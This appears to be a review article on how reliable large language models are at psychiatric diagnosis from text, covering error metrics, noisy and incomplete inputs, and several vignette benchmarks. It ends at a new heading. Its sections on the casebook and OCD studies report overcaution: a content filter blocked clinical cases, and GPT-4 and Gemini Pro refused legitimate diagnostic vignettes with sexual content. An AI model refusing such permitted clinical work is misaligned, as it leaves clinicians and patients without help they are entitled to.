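# Reliability of large language models in psychiatric diagnosis from text: errors, noisy inputs and robustness testing

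## Psychiatric diagnosis from text and how its errors are counted

A large language model (LLM) is a program that is trained on very large amounts of text and answers written requests in words. ChatGPT made LLMs widely available in November 2022, and researchers soon began giving them descriptions of people and asking whether those people had depression or another psychiatric condition. Psychiatry suits this kind of test because much of its evidence is verbal. Leung, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings*, point out that some symptoms are features of speech, such as the disorganized talk of psychosis or the talkativeness of mania.

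### How a psychiatrist reaches a diagnosis

Two manuals define psychiatric diagnoses and their codes: the American DSM-5-TR and the international ICD-10. Most DSM entries work as a set of rules. For major depressive disorder, the manual lists nine symptoms: depressed mood, loss of interest or pleasure, a change in weight or appetite, sleeping too little or too much, agitation or slowing, fatigue, feelings of worthlessness or guilt, poor concentration, and recurrent thoughts of death or suicide. A person must have had at least five of these nearly every day for two weeks, including depressed mood or loss of interest. *Towards automatic text-based estimation of depression through symptom prediction* notes that many different mixtures of symptoms therefore carry the same label. Counting gives 227 combinations that satisfy the rule, and two patients with the same diagnosis may share only one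 symptom.

Besides counting symptoms, the clinician must establish that they cause real distress or impair the person's work, social life or other important activities, and must rule out other explanations. *Evaluation of major depression in a routine clinical assessment* uses criteria that follow the older DSM-IV-TR wording, which excludes symptoms caused by a drug, a medication or a medical condition such as an underactive thyroid, as well as most cases of recent bereavement. DSM-5 dropped the bereavement exclusion, a change that Florian Seemüller discusses in *DSM-5*, a collection of psychiatrists' views on the manual. The correct diagnosis for a text about a recent widow may therefore depend on the edition used, and a model's training text presumably contains both sets of criteria.

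Diagnosis also depends on the patient's history. *Reconceptualizing bipolar disorder through an integrative biological lens* describes the DSM-5-TR criteria, under which one manic episode is enough for a diagnosis of bipolar I disorder. The episode must involve abnormally elevated or irritable mood and raised energy for at least a week, or for any length of time if the person needs hospital care, along with at least three other symptoms (four if the mood is only irritable). Someone who meets every criterion for depression today but had a manic episode ten years ago has bipolar disorder. A description of only the past month therefore cannot show whether a depressed patient has depression or bipolar disorder.

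A blood test can reveal a thyroid problem, but no laboratory test confirms depression itself. In *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*, Surís, Holliday and North (2016) write that the psychiatrists Eli Robins and Samuel Guze wanted laboratory data to be one of five kinds of evidence behind any diagnosis, but conceded that psychiatry mostly lacked it. Surís and her coauthors expected diagnosis to keep relying on the patient's history and the current criteria for the foreseeable future. They also describe a 1970 comparison of hospital admissions, from before clinicians shared explicit criteria, which found that many New York patients diagnosed with schizophrenia would have been diagnosed with manic-depressive illness in London.

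### What the model receives

In a typical test, a researcher gives the model an instruction (the prompt) and a text about a person, then reads the diagnosis in the reply. The researcher may ask for a yes or no on a single condition, the most likely diagnosis, or every diagnosis that applies.

The texts vary much more than the prompts. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health* (Lokadjaja, Kho and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 studies, 31 of them on diagnosis, and sorts their material into five kinds. Six of the diagnostic studies used medical examination questions, seven used vignettes (short written descriptions of a real or invented patient), seven used clinical data such as interviews and health records, five used personal writing such as diaries and messages, and six used social media posts. The review also covers older programs such as BERT, which sort text into categories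 and do not write answers. Only 13 of the 41 studies checked a model against clinicians' assessments of real patients.

Who wrote the text matters because an expert has already decided what was worth recording in a vignette or a hospital note. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomized study of general medicine with 1,298 members of the public. Three LLMs identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of scenarios when given the prepared text. The figure fell below 34.5% when ordinary users had to describe the problem in conversation. Something similar may hold for depression. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis that covers many kinds of program besides LLMs, reports a pooled accuracy of 84% on structured clinical interviews and 70% on free conversation between patients and therapists.

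### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose a model screens 1,000 people, 5% of whom are depressed. Its sensitivity (the share of depressed people it identifies) and specificity (the share of people without depression it correctly clears) are both 0.8.

| | Depressed (50 people) | Not depressed (950 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer: depressed | 40 | 190 |
| Model's answer: not depressed | 10 | 760 |

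The model finds 40 of the 50 depressed people and raises 190 false alarms. Its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of the diagnoses it names that are true, is 40 out of 230, or about 17%. Roughly five out of six people whom it flags are not depressed. In general,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

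where prevalence is the share of the screened group that has the condition. The result depends heavily on that last quantity. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Explainable Machine Learning Models* quotes a World Health Organization estimate that 3.8% of the population lives with depression, and at that rate the same model's PPV drops to about 14%. In a dataset where half the people are depressed it climbs to 80%, with no change at all in the model. A good PPV from a balanced research dataset therefore promises little about screening in the general population.

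Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 80% in the example. It is a poor measure when a condition is rare, because a program that always answered "not depressed" would reach 95% without identifying anyone who has depression.

Psychiatric patients often have several diagnoses, which changes the arithmetic a little. Suppose the reference standard, the set of diagnoses that a study counts as correct, contains major depression and alcohol use disorder. A model names both but adds generalized anxiety disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Sensitivity is 100% and PPV is 50%. This is over-diagnosis, which sensitivity alone does not reflect. Specificity is also of little use because it stays high when a model names two wrong disorders but leaves out the hundreds of others in the manual. Under-diagnosis is the reverse error, in which the model omits a condition that the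 reference standard contains.

### Noise and ambiguity

A man writes that for three weeks he has felt low, slept badly, eaten little, had no energy and thought himself worthless, that he can barely do his job, and that he has never had a manic episode. He takes no drugs or medication, and his doctor has found no physical illness. Adding typos and a digression about his car introduces noise, which changes the wording but not the clinical facts, so the diagnosis should stay the same. Deleting the three weeks and the remark about mania instead makes the text ambiguous, because it no longer contains the facts needed to choose between major depression, bipolar disorder and a few days of low mood. A model should then widen the differential diagnosis (the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms) or abstain (decline to commit to a diagnosis). A model that gave the same confident answer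 to all three versions would look stable, but its confidence would be unjustified on the third.

Writers use "ambiguous" and "underspecified" inconsistently. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) reserves "ambiguous" for a request with more than one possible reading and calls a clear question with missing case facts "underspecified". Missing facts matter most in diagnosis, partly because nothing in the text shows that they are missing. The user may not know which facts the model lacks, and the model can assume a value for them and answer confidently.

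Sivanathan and colleagues argue that clinicians, unlike models, respond to a sparse history by considering more possibilities and asking questions. They cite a simulation of 1,000 headache consultations. When researchers cut the information to 20% of the full history, the rate at which a model flagged a case as not yet decidable rose only from 5.2% to 13.8%, and its list of possible diagnoses did not widen.

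Some cases can be decided even when facts are missing, so abstaining is not always correct. Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) built *ClinDet-Bench* around this, using 16 scoring systems from general medicine, each with a threshold. For each incomplete case, they worked out the lowest and highest scores the patient could have. If both fall on the same side of the threshold, the case is decidable. If the threshold lies between them, the correct answer is "unable to determine". The symptom count for depression works the same way. A text that documents five symptoms, including low mood, meets the count even if it never mentions concentration. If it documents four and leaves one unmentioned, the count is undecided. If it documents only three and leaves one unmentioned, the count cannot reach five.

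The eight models in that experiment, the newest from late 2025, got nearly all the complete cases right. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right on 93% of them and on 85% of the incomplete but decidable ones. On the undecidable cases it was right 11% of the time, or 57% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Adding an instruction to choose "unable to determine" when uncertain did not help it further. The same combined prompt raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 64% to 86% on undecidable cases but lowered it from 81% to 62% on decidable ones, so needless abstention offset much of the gain. The team's physician classified 125 errors and attributed 102 of them to filling in a plausible value for a missing item. The test has only 94 cases, so each percentage is a rough estimate, but the gap between complete and undecidable cases is far too large to be explained by sample size.

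In tests of robustness to noise, a rewrite meant to change only the style may alter a clinical fact by mistake. To control for this, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with physicians on triage in general medicine, deciding whether a patient can manage at home, needs a visit or needs a test. On the original texts, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. GPT-4o lost about 10 points when the patient's description became more emotional or colloquial. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewriting. Averaged over changes of tone and gender, the physicians' accuracy on these cases changed by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.6 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0. Rewrites that changed the case may therefore explain part of GPT-4o's drop in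 accuracy, but not all of it. The researchers add that an unchanged yes-or-no recommendation does not prove that two texts are clinically equivalent.

### When accuracy stays the same and the answers do not

Even a model whose accuracy survives noise may be unreliable. Suppose that it diagnoses 70 of 100 cases correctly. After researchers add typos, 10 right answers turn wrong and 10 wrong answers turn right. Accuracy is 70% before and after, yet 20 patients have a different diagnosis. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the diagnosis changes after the text is altered, is 20%. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications*, write it as

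$$\text{Flip} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[f(p_i) \neq f(p_i')\right]$$

Here $f(p_i)$ is the model's answer to the original text of case $i$, $f(p_i')$ is its answer to the altered text, and the bracket equals 1 when the two differ and 0 when they match. The change in accuracy is only the number of answers that go from wrong to right minus the number that go from right to wrong. The flip rate includes both kinds of change, as well as changes from one wrong diagnosis to another, which don't affect accuracy.

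Zhao and Yang put a false health claim before public health questions and found that two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, each changed about 19.5% of their answers. Accuracy fell by 6 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 8 for GPT-4.1-Nano, a difference of six answers out of the 300 each model gave. The more solid result is that, for both models, the share of changed answers was more than twice the drop in accuracy.

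When a model changes its diagnosis, the new answer also matters. A change from depression to bipolar disorder could lead to a different prescription, while a change to "unsure" sends the case back to a person. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Visual and Textual Perturbations* (2026) separates these outcomes for models that read medical images together with text. None of GPT-5.4's changed answers ended in "unsure", but under one alteration of the text, 67% of Qwen3-VL-32B's did.

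Some flips are unrelated to the alteration, because LLMs usually choose their words partly at random and can give different answers to the same text. If 6% of diagnoses change on a plain repeat, most of an 8% flip rate after adding typos could be due to chance. To reduce this variation, Zhao and Yang set the models' randomness control to zero, while Gourabathina's team asked each question three times and took the majority answer. Repeating a question does not show whether the answer is correct. In *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026), a study of incomplete health questions, several set-ups returned the same wrong diagnosis on every repetition.

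### How far clinicians agree with each other

All of these measures except the flip rate and run-to-run variation need a correct answer to compare with, and in psychiatry that answer is uncertain. The best-known evidence of this comes from the trials that preceded the fifth edition of the American diagnostic manual, reported in *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013). Patients at eleven academic centers each saw two clinicians on separate occasions. The clinicians interviewed them in their usual way and did not know of any earlier diagnosis.

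The trials measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. If two clinicians each diagnosed depression in 30% of patients at random, they would agree on 58% of patients on average (9% where both say yes and 49% where both say no). For clinicians with these diagnosis rates, kappa is the observed agreement above 58%, divided by the remaining 42%. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

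| Diagnosis in adults | Kappa | Values at individual sites |
|---|---|---|
| Post-traumatic stress disorder | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.69 |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.27 and 0.73 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.39 and 0.50 |
| Major depressive disorder | 0.28 | 0.13, 0.25, 0.27 and 0.42 |
| Generalized anxiety disorder | 0.20 | one site only |

In a clinic where 30% of patients have a diagnosis of depression, a kappa of 0.28 means that two clinicians agree on about 70% of patients. At the same rate of PTSD, they would agree on about 86%. The criteria for depression had not changed from the previous edition, so new wording cannot explain the low agreement. The trial report points to overlapping conditions. One clinician may record PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol use disorder in a patient, while another attributes all the symptoms to PTSD, so they agree only on PTSD. Earlier trials had often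 excluded such patients or used structured research interviews.

An LLM that matched one clinician on 70% of these patients would be doing about as well as a second clinician, but the score would not show whether the LLM or the clinician was wrong when they disagreed. Two clinicians can also agree on a wrong diagnosis. Vignettes avoid this problem because the writer usually starts from a known diagnosis, but they describe tidier cases than those in most clinics. Other studies take their labels from questionnaires or self-reports, which introduce different kinds of errors.

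### The pooled results

Leung and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 for tests of general-purpose LLMs in mental health care and included 66 studies. Only eight of the studies on screening and diagnosis reported figures comparable enough to combine. Even those eight covered a mix of depression, anxiety, PTSD and suicide risk, and they compared the models with reference standards ranging from symptom scales to psychiatrists' diagnoses.

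| Model | Pooled sensitivity | 95% prediction interval | Pooled specificity | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.02–1.00 | 0.77 | 0.10–0.99 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.96 | 0.95–0.96 |
| GPT-3 | 0.61 | 0.10–0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87–0.96 |

A prediction interval gives the range in which the result of a new study would probably fall. For GPT-4's sensitivity it runs from 2% to 100%, almost the whole possible range. Each model's pooled averages come from only four or five estimates, and the sets of studies differ between models, so the averages are weak evidence about which model is better. They do show why sensitivity should not be read alone. In the screening example, where 50 of 1,000 people are depressed, GPT-4's averages imply a PPV of about 16% and GPT-3.5's about 48%, although GPT-3.5 would miss more of the depressed people. All three models are now old,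 and Leung and colleagues found too few comparable results to pool them for any newer model.

The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence on screening and diagnosis as low, largely because of how researchers had gathered it. Of the 29 studies, 14 were retrospective, meaning they ran models on existing records or transcripts, and 13 used vignettes or other simulated cases. Only two were prospective, meaning they collected data as the study went along. One, with a very small sample, found that a GPT-based conversation agreed closely with clinical diagnosis of depression and did better than a standard questionnaire. The other used an LLM to rate the sentiment of short written responses and found that the ratings predicted whether depressive symptoms would worsen, which is closer to monitoring than to diagnosis.

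## Textbook cases: 106 vignettes and too many diagnoses

Of the 66 studies that Leung and colleagues reviewed, 37 used vignettes or simulated cases. One convenient source of vignettes is *DSM-5-TR Clinical Cases*, a teaching book based on the American manual. Each case describes a patient over several paragraphs and lists the author's diagnoses separately, so a researcher can give a model the description without the diagnoses.

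Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Reasoning and Self-Verification for Psychiatric Diagnosis in Generalist Large Language Models*, used 106 cases from 19 of the manual's categories. The case writers had assigned 163 diagnoses in all. Sixty-two patients had one diagnosis, 43 had between two and five, and one had none.

### What the models named

The team tested two models from OpenAI (GPT-4.1 and o3-pro) and two from Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro), all released in the first half of 2025. o3-pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered directly.

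The plain prompt told the model that the case described a patient with "one or more" psychiatric diagnoses and asked for a list of those that applied. It also told the model to leave out incorrect diagnoses and those that were only possible, which already discouraged long lists. The researchers compared each list with the author's. They ignored specifiers such as severity, and they counted all forms of neurocognitive disorder (dementia and milder decline) as one category and delirium as another. They matched diagnoses this way to give the models the best chance of a correct score, and they acknowledge that it may overstate the models' accuracy.

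The table gives the counts for the plain prompt and for a second step, in which the model compared its candidate diagnoses in pairs.

| Model | Procedure | Diagnoses named | True | False | Missed | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain prompt | 257 | 124 | 133 | 39 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| | With pairwise step | 200 | 121 | 79 | 42 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain prompt | 213 | 127 | 86 | 36 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
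| | With pairwise step | 188 | 121 | 67 | 42 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4.1 | Plain prompt | 233 | 125 | 108 | 38 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| | With pairwise step | 192 | 120 | 72 | 43 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| o3-pro | Plain prompt | 183 | 135 | 48 | 28 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| | With pairwise step | 166 | 126 | 40 | 37 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

Sensitivity and PPV in the table are averages over patients, so they differ a little from values calculated from the total counts. For example, 124 of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 257 diagnoses were correct, or 48%, but its average PPV per patient was 53%. The pooled figure is lower because long lists with many errors weigh more heavily in it.

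With the plain prompt, the four models found similar numbers of true diagnoses, between 124 and 135, but their false diagnoses ranged from 48 to 133. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash added more than one false diagnosis per patient, and o3-pro added fewer than one for every two patients.

Given how often clinicians disagreed in the DSM-5 field trials, another psychiatrist would probably have accepted some of these "false" diagnoses. Sarma and colleagues did not ask clinicians to diagnose the same cases, so nobody knows how many a psychiatrist would have made under the same rules. Such disagreement seems unlikely to explain most of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 133, since o3-pro had 48 when its answers were compared with the same authors' diagnoses using the same matching.

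### Comparing candidates in pairs

Clinicians are supposed to ask whether one condition accounts for the symptoms of another. A patient with major depression who sleeps badly doesn't usually need a separate diagnosis of insomnia disorder. The pairwise step, which the paper calls self-verification, automates this check. The program takes two diagnoses from the model's list and asks the same model whether the patient needs both or whether one better explains the symptoms. If the model keeps only one, the program permanently removes the other from the list. It continues through the remaining pairs and stops early if only one diagnosis is left.

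Subtracting the rows of the table shows what the step removed.

| Model | False diagnoses removed | True diagnoses removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 6 |
| o3-pro | 8 | 9 |

For Gemini 2.5 Flash this was a very good trade. For o3-pro it was close to a loss, yet the model's PPV still rose slightly. The reason is arithmetic. If a list holds $T$ true and $F$ false diagnoses, and the filter removes $t$ true and $f$ false ones, PPV goes up whenever

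$$\frac{t}{t+f} < \frac{T}{T+F}$$

that is, whenever the removed diagnoses are true less often than the list as a whole. Of the 17 diagnoses that o3-pro dropped, 53% were true, against 74% of its original list. So PPV can improve while the filter throws out more right answers than wrong ones, and a report that gave only PPV would have counted this as a success.

The step also cannot correct omissions, because it never adds a diagnosis. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 39 diagnoses at the start, so even a perfect filter would leave its pooled sensitivity at 76%. A wrong diagnosis that is alone on its list also stays, because there is nothing to compare it with. When both diagnoses in a pair are wrong, the question can remove at most one of them.

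The published prompt template has places for the names of the two diagnoses but none for the case description, and the team sent every prompt without any earlier input. If they used the template exactly as printed, the model chose between two diagnoses without seeing the case description. It could apply general knowledge about which disorders overlap, but it couldn't check whether, for example, this patient had panic attacks before the depression began. That might explain some of the true diagnoses it dropped, though the paper does not examine individual decisions.

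The pairwise step and the use of a reasoning model each raised PPV significantly (P = .007 and P = .009), and neither changed sensitivity significantly. The interaction between them was not significant, but the study had limited power to detect one, and the raw gains from the pairwise step shrank as the starting point improved: 10 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 7 for GPT-4.1, 4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2 for o3-pro. Choosing a better model also did more than adding the step to a weaker one. Gemini 2.5 Flash still had 79 false diagnoses with the pairwise step, while o3-pro had 48 without it.

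### The patient with no disorder

In case 7.2.1, the author's answer was that no diagnosis applied, but every model named at least one. This error matters most for screening, though one case is too few to estimate how often it occurs. The prompt had said that the patient had one or more diagnoses, so an empty list would have contradicted it. The pairwise step could not correct the error because it always keeps at least one diagnosis.

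A fair test would need many people without a disorder and a prompt that allowed "none" as an answer. Under those conditions, models may well under-diagnose instead. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals on first-person accounts by people with and without personality disorders. GPT-4o wrongly classed cases as healthy ten times and GPT-4.1 five times, while the GPT-5 versions each did so two or three times. But the models also over-diagnosed borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods, relationships and self-image. They were right 72.7% of the time when they named it, while the professionals missed some cases but were right every time they named it. How far a model over-diagnoses seems to depend on the condition and on which answers the prompt allows, so the rates from the casebook shouldn't be applied to other tasks.

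Google's models returned no answer for two of the 106 cases because a content filter blocked them, even though the researchers had turned the safety settings off or down to the minimum. They scored each blocked case as an empty list, so all its true diagnoses counted as missed. Two cases have little effect on the average, but in a clinic the system would return nothing for such patients, and the filter may more often block cases where symptoms involve sex or violence.

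### Expert decision trees

The same group had earlier tried to prevent over-diagnosis at the start, without a filter at the end. In *Integrating expert knowledge into large language models improves performance for psychiatric reasoning*, Sarma, Hanss and colleagues (2026) adapted the decision trees in the *DSM-5-TR Handbook of Differential Diagnosis* for LLMs. The models answered yes-or-no questions about each case, and each answer determined the next question until the branch ended in a diagnosis. The experiment used 93 vignettes from the same casebook, some for refining the prompts and the rest for testing, according to Dolan's (2026) news report, *AI chatbots tend to overdiagnose mental health conditions*.

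With a direct prompt, GPT-4o, the best of the three OpenAI models in the experiment, had a sensitivity of 76.7% and a PPV of 40.4%. With the refined trees, PPV rose to 65.3% and sensitivity fell to 70.9%. By these figures, the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and PPV) rose from about 0.53 to about 0.68. GPT-4o's drop in sensitivity was not statistically significant, but the trees significantly lowered sensitivity in four of the six experiments and raised PPV in all six.

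Unlike the pairwise filter, a tree could lead a model to a diagnosis it would not have named unprompted, but most of the gain came from fewer false diagnoses. The trees also took work to adapt. According to Dolan, the models at first confused substance use with the side effects of medicines and misread terms such as "ego-dystonic", which describes thoughts a person experiences as alien and unwanted. A tree makes the order of reasoning explicit, but the model still has to interpret each question, and a wrong "yes" near the top sends the case down the wrong branch.

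GPT-4o had a PPV of 40% with the direct prompt. In the later experiment, the four 2025 models had PPVs of 53% to 76%. The two experiments used different selections of cases, so the comparison is rough, but newer models seem to over-diagnose less.

### Better results on other vignettes

Other vignette studies report more favorable results. Lokadjaja and colleagues judged that LLMs, mostly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, generally did well in such tests and sometimes matched or beat professionals.

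*Large language models outperform mental and medical health care professionals* (Kim, Leonte and colleagues, 2024) tested models on obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people have unwanted, intrusive thoughts and perform repetitive acts to relieve them. The researchers took 19 vignettes from five earlier studies and asked GPT-4, Google's Gemini Pro and Meta's Llama 3 for the three most likely diagnoses in order. GPT-4 put OCD first in all 16 vignettes that it answered, Gemini Pro in 15 of 16, and Llama 3 in 18 of 19. In the original studies, doctoral trainees in psychology had recognized OCD 81.5% of the time, members of the American Psychological Association 61.1% and primary care physicians 49.5%.

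Clinicians did badly mainly on particular kinds of obsession. Primary care physicians recognized fears of contamination in 67.7% of cases, but unwanted thoughts about sexual orientation in only 15.4%. The models did much better on the kinds clinicians often missed, which matters because patients with OCD wait years for treatment on average. But GPT-4 refused all three vignettes about unwanted sexual thoughts about children, citing a content violation, and Gemini Pro refused three vignettes with sexual content. If each refusal counts as a failure, the models' joint score falls from 96% to 86%, GPT-4's to 84% and Gemini Pro's to 79%. All three scores are still far above the physicians', though Gemini Pro's drops below the trainees'.

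The comparison has other limits. The clinicians' answers came from earlier studies (2013 to 2022), and not every group of clinicians saw every vignette. The vignettes had already been published, so they may have been in the models' training data. The models ranked the right diagnosis first for all seven vignettes of other disorders, which is reassuring, but seven cases are too few to measure how often a model would diagnose OCD in someone who doesn't have it. The researchers also scored only the first of the three diagnoses on each list.

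Newer work also hides over-diagnosis by scoring only one answer per case. Fong, Carollo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-Based Large Language Models*, used 46 anonymized cases of real patients, 43 in Italian and three in English, whom psychiatrists at university hospitals had diagnosed. Two clinical psychologists scored each main diagnosis as 1 for a match, 0.5 for a closely related disorder and 0 for an unrelated one. Average scores across three prompts and two case layouts ranged from 0.86 to 0.95 for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and from 0.73 to 0.88 for GPT-3.5. The newer model's scores also varied less with the wording of the prompt, although Fong, Carollo and colleagues note that scores so near the top of the scale leave little room for differences to appear. Because the cases came from hospitals, not textbooks, the result is good evidence that a recent model can identify the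 main problem from a prepared summary. The study did not measure how many further diagnoses the model would add if asked for all that apply.

*Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot ("CapyEngine") for Mental Disorders* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) compared GPT-4o with three mental health professionals on 35 short cases from American licensing exams, asking for ten possible diagnoses per case. GPT-4o beat the professionals when the correct diagnosis could appear anywhere in the first ten, or the first five. When only the first one counted, its accuracy dropped by 69 percentage points, so its first answer can't have been right more than 31% of the time. The professionals' accuracy dropped by 26 points, which put them slightly ahead, at the edge of statistical significance. The prompt asked for the "top ten potential diagnoses" but did not explicitly ask for them in order of likelihood,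 which may have lowered GPT-4o's first-answer accuracy. Still, a list that nearly always contains the right diagnosis is easy to mistake for diagnostic skill, and a clinician would have to narrow it down.

### Could the models have memorized the casebook?

The answers to published vignettes may have been in a model's training data. PsyPost's *ChatGPT produces accurate psychiatric diagnoses from case vignettes, study finds* raised this concern about an early test of ChatGPT 3.5 on a published casebook, noting that the chatbot could produce quite a few details of the book.

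Sarma and colleagues tested whether the models could reproduce the vignettes from memory. They cut each of the 106 vignettes at two places, after the third sentence and at the halfway point. They gave each model the opening and asked for the next two or three sentences exactly as in the original, or a plausible continuation if the model did not recognize the text. They measured overlap with the real text by checking for sentences reproduced exactly and by calculating two scores that run from 0 to 1. ROUGE-L is based on the longest sequence of words that both texts share in the same order, even with gaps, and BLEU-4 is based on shared runs of up to four words.

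No model reproduced a single sentence. Average ROUGE-L was between 0.11 and 0.15, and average BLEU-4 was about 0.01. Two English passages about the same patient will overlap that much through common words alone, so the models almost certainly had not memorized the book word for word in a form that this prompt could bring out.

The models' failure to recite the text is weaker evidence against exposure in training than it looks. A model can learn a patient's diagnosis from a summary, a student's notes or a discussion of the case without being able to quote the original. The prompt also offered an easy alternative to recall, and companies train some models not to reproduce copyrighted text. The paper describes no control passage that the models were known to have memorized, which would have shown whether the method can detect memorization at all. The paper acknowledges that exposure in training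 remains possible, although the book's license does not allow such use.

Memorization would raise scores, so the true PPV on unseen cases would be lower than the reported one. A model that had memorized the answer key would also be unlikely to have named 133 diagnoses that are not in it. Memorization probably distorts the measured effect of the pairwise step less than it distorts comparisons between models, because the pairwise step compares each model with itself. If o3-pro's training data included more discussion of these cases than Gemini 2.5 Flash's, part of o3-pro's lead would come from that.

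### PsychiatryBench

The casebook covers one kind of task. Fouda, Hassan and colleagues (2026) built a much larger test, *PsychiatryBench*, from psychiatric textbooks and casebooks. Its 5,188 items cover eleven tasks, including diagnosis, treatment, management plans and exam questions. The team ran 15 models on it, the newest from the third quarter of 2025.

On the 467 diagnosis items, scores ranged from 70.8% for OpenAI's open model GPT-oss to 89.9% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning enabled. GPT-5 scored 88.2%. Another task asked models to assign specific disorders from a standard list to 418 case descriptions. For this task, the researchers also reported subset accuracy, which counts a case as right only if the model's set of disorders matches the reference set exactly. GPT-5's subset accuracy was 45%, and no model exceeded 46%. Even with broad categories such as "mood disorders",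 the best result was GPT-5's 59%.

The gap comes partly from the scoring. For the diagnosis items, another LLM, Llama 3.3 70B, judged how similar each answer was to the textbook's, and an answer that lists the right disorder among others may still be rated as similar. Under subset accuracy, a list with one diagnosis too many or one too few counts as wrong. The measure therefore can't show whether over-diagnosis was the main problem, but it shows that producing exactly the right set is much harder than producing something close to it.

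Llama 3.3 was both the judge and one of the 15 models tested, so it could have favored itself. It did not obviously do so, since its average was the fourth lowest, but according to the paper, panels of psychiatrists still need to validate the scores. The paper also says that the textbooks were probably in the models' training data. One of its sources is *DSM-5 Clinical Cases*, the earlier edition of the book that Sarma's group used.

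The reasoning models' higher PPV on the 106 vignettes may have another cause, because GPT-4.1 and o3-pro differ in more than reasoning, as do the two Gemini models. In PsychiatryBench, Fouda and colleagues ran two models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning did not reliably produce a more accurate list of disorders. With reasoning on, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 78% to 85% on the diagnosis items, but its rate of exactly correct sets of disorders fell from 36% to 14%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed on either measure.

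The researchers also varied the format of some exam questions but not their content. Usually, several short cases share one list of 8 to 15 options and the model answers them together; in the other version, it answers each case separately. Over 514 questions, GPT-5's answers switched between right and wrong on about 6%, and those of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 on about 22%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 72.0% on the grouped version and 83.6% on the separate one. Some of the switches may be run-to-run variation, but chance is unlikely to explain a difference of nearly 12 points in the overall score.

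## Incomplete and ambiguous descriptions: the MentalBench experiments

The casebook vignettes contain enough facts for a careful reader to reach the author's diagnosis. Patients often leave out the fact that matters most, and tests on complete cases can't show how a model responds when that happens. *MENTALBENCH* (Song, Kang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test in which the researchers decide which facts each case contains. A model that knows the diagnostic criteria but misjudges how far the facts support a diagnosis should do well on some of these cases and badly on others.

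### From diagnostic rules to invented patients

The team first built a graph, or network of linked entries, that encodes the DSM-5 criteria for 23 disorders. A psychiatrist and a clinical psychologist helped build and check it. The graph contains 84 symptoms in 23 groups. For the "depressive episode" group, for example, it includes the DSM-5 rules on duration and number of symptoms.

Another 87 entries cover differential diagnosis. Each one links a disorder to another that resembles it and stores what makes the diagnosis uncertain, what separates the two disorders, and a rule for choosing each one. In the entry for major depression and bipolar I disorder, manic symptoms make the diagnosis uncertain, and if the patient has ever had a full manic episode, the diagnosis is bipolar I disorder.

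To make the cases, the researchers drew a set of symptoms from the graph, assigned it to five invented patients who differed in age, occupation and so on, and had three LLMs each describe every patient in 150 to 200 words. They produced four types of case.

| Type | What the text contains | Correct answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Chart | A clinical summary that meets every criterion | One diagnosis | 1,725 |
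| 2. Self-report | The patient's own words, usually with too few symptoms | One diagnosis | 3,450 |
| 3. Ambiguous | A self-report that fits two disorders, without the deciding fact | Both diagnoses | 6,525 |
| 4. Resolved | A similar self-report with the deciding fact added | One diagnosis | 13,050 |

Song and colleagues call the last type "unambiguous". Every question offers four diagnoses to choose from. In types 3 and 4, two of these are the competing pair and the other two are less closely related.

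The 24,750 texts come from 1,650 symptom sets. Three LLMs each wrote up every set for five patients, so the test is effectively smaller than the number of texts suggests, and any flaw in a set recurs in 15 texts. These LLMs belong to the same families as some of the models tested, but that seems to have mattered little, since GPT-5.1's accuracy varied by only about one point between the three writers' texts.

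### One patient in three versions

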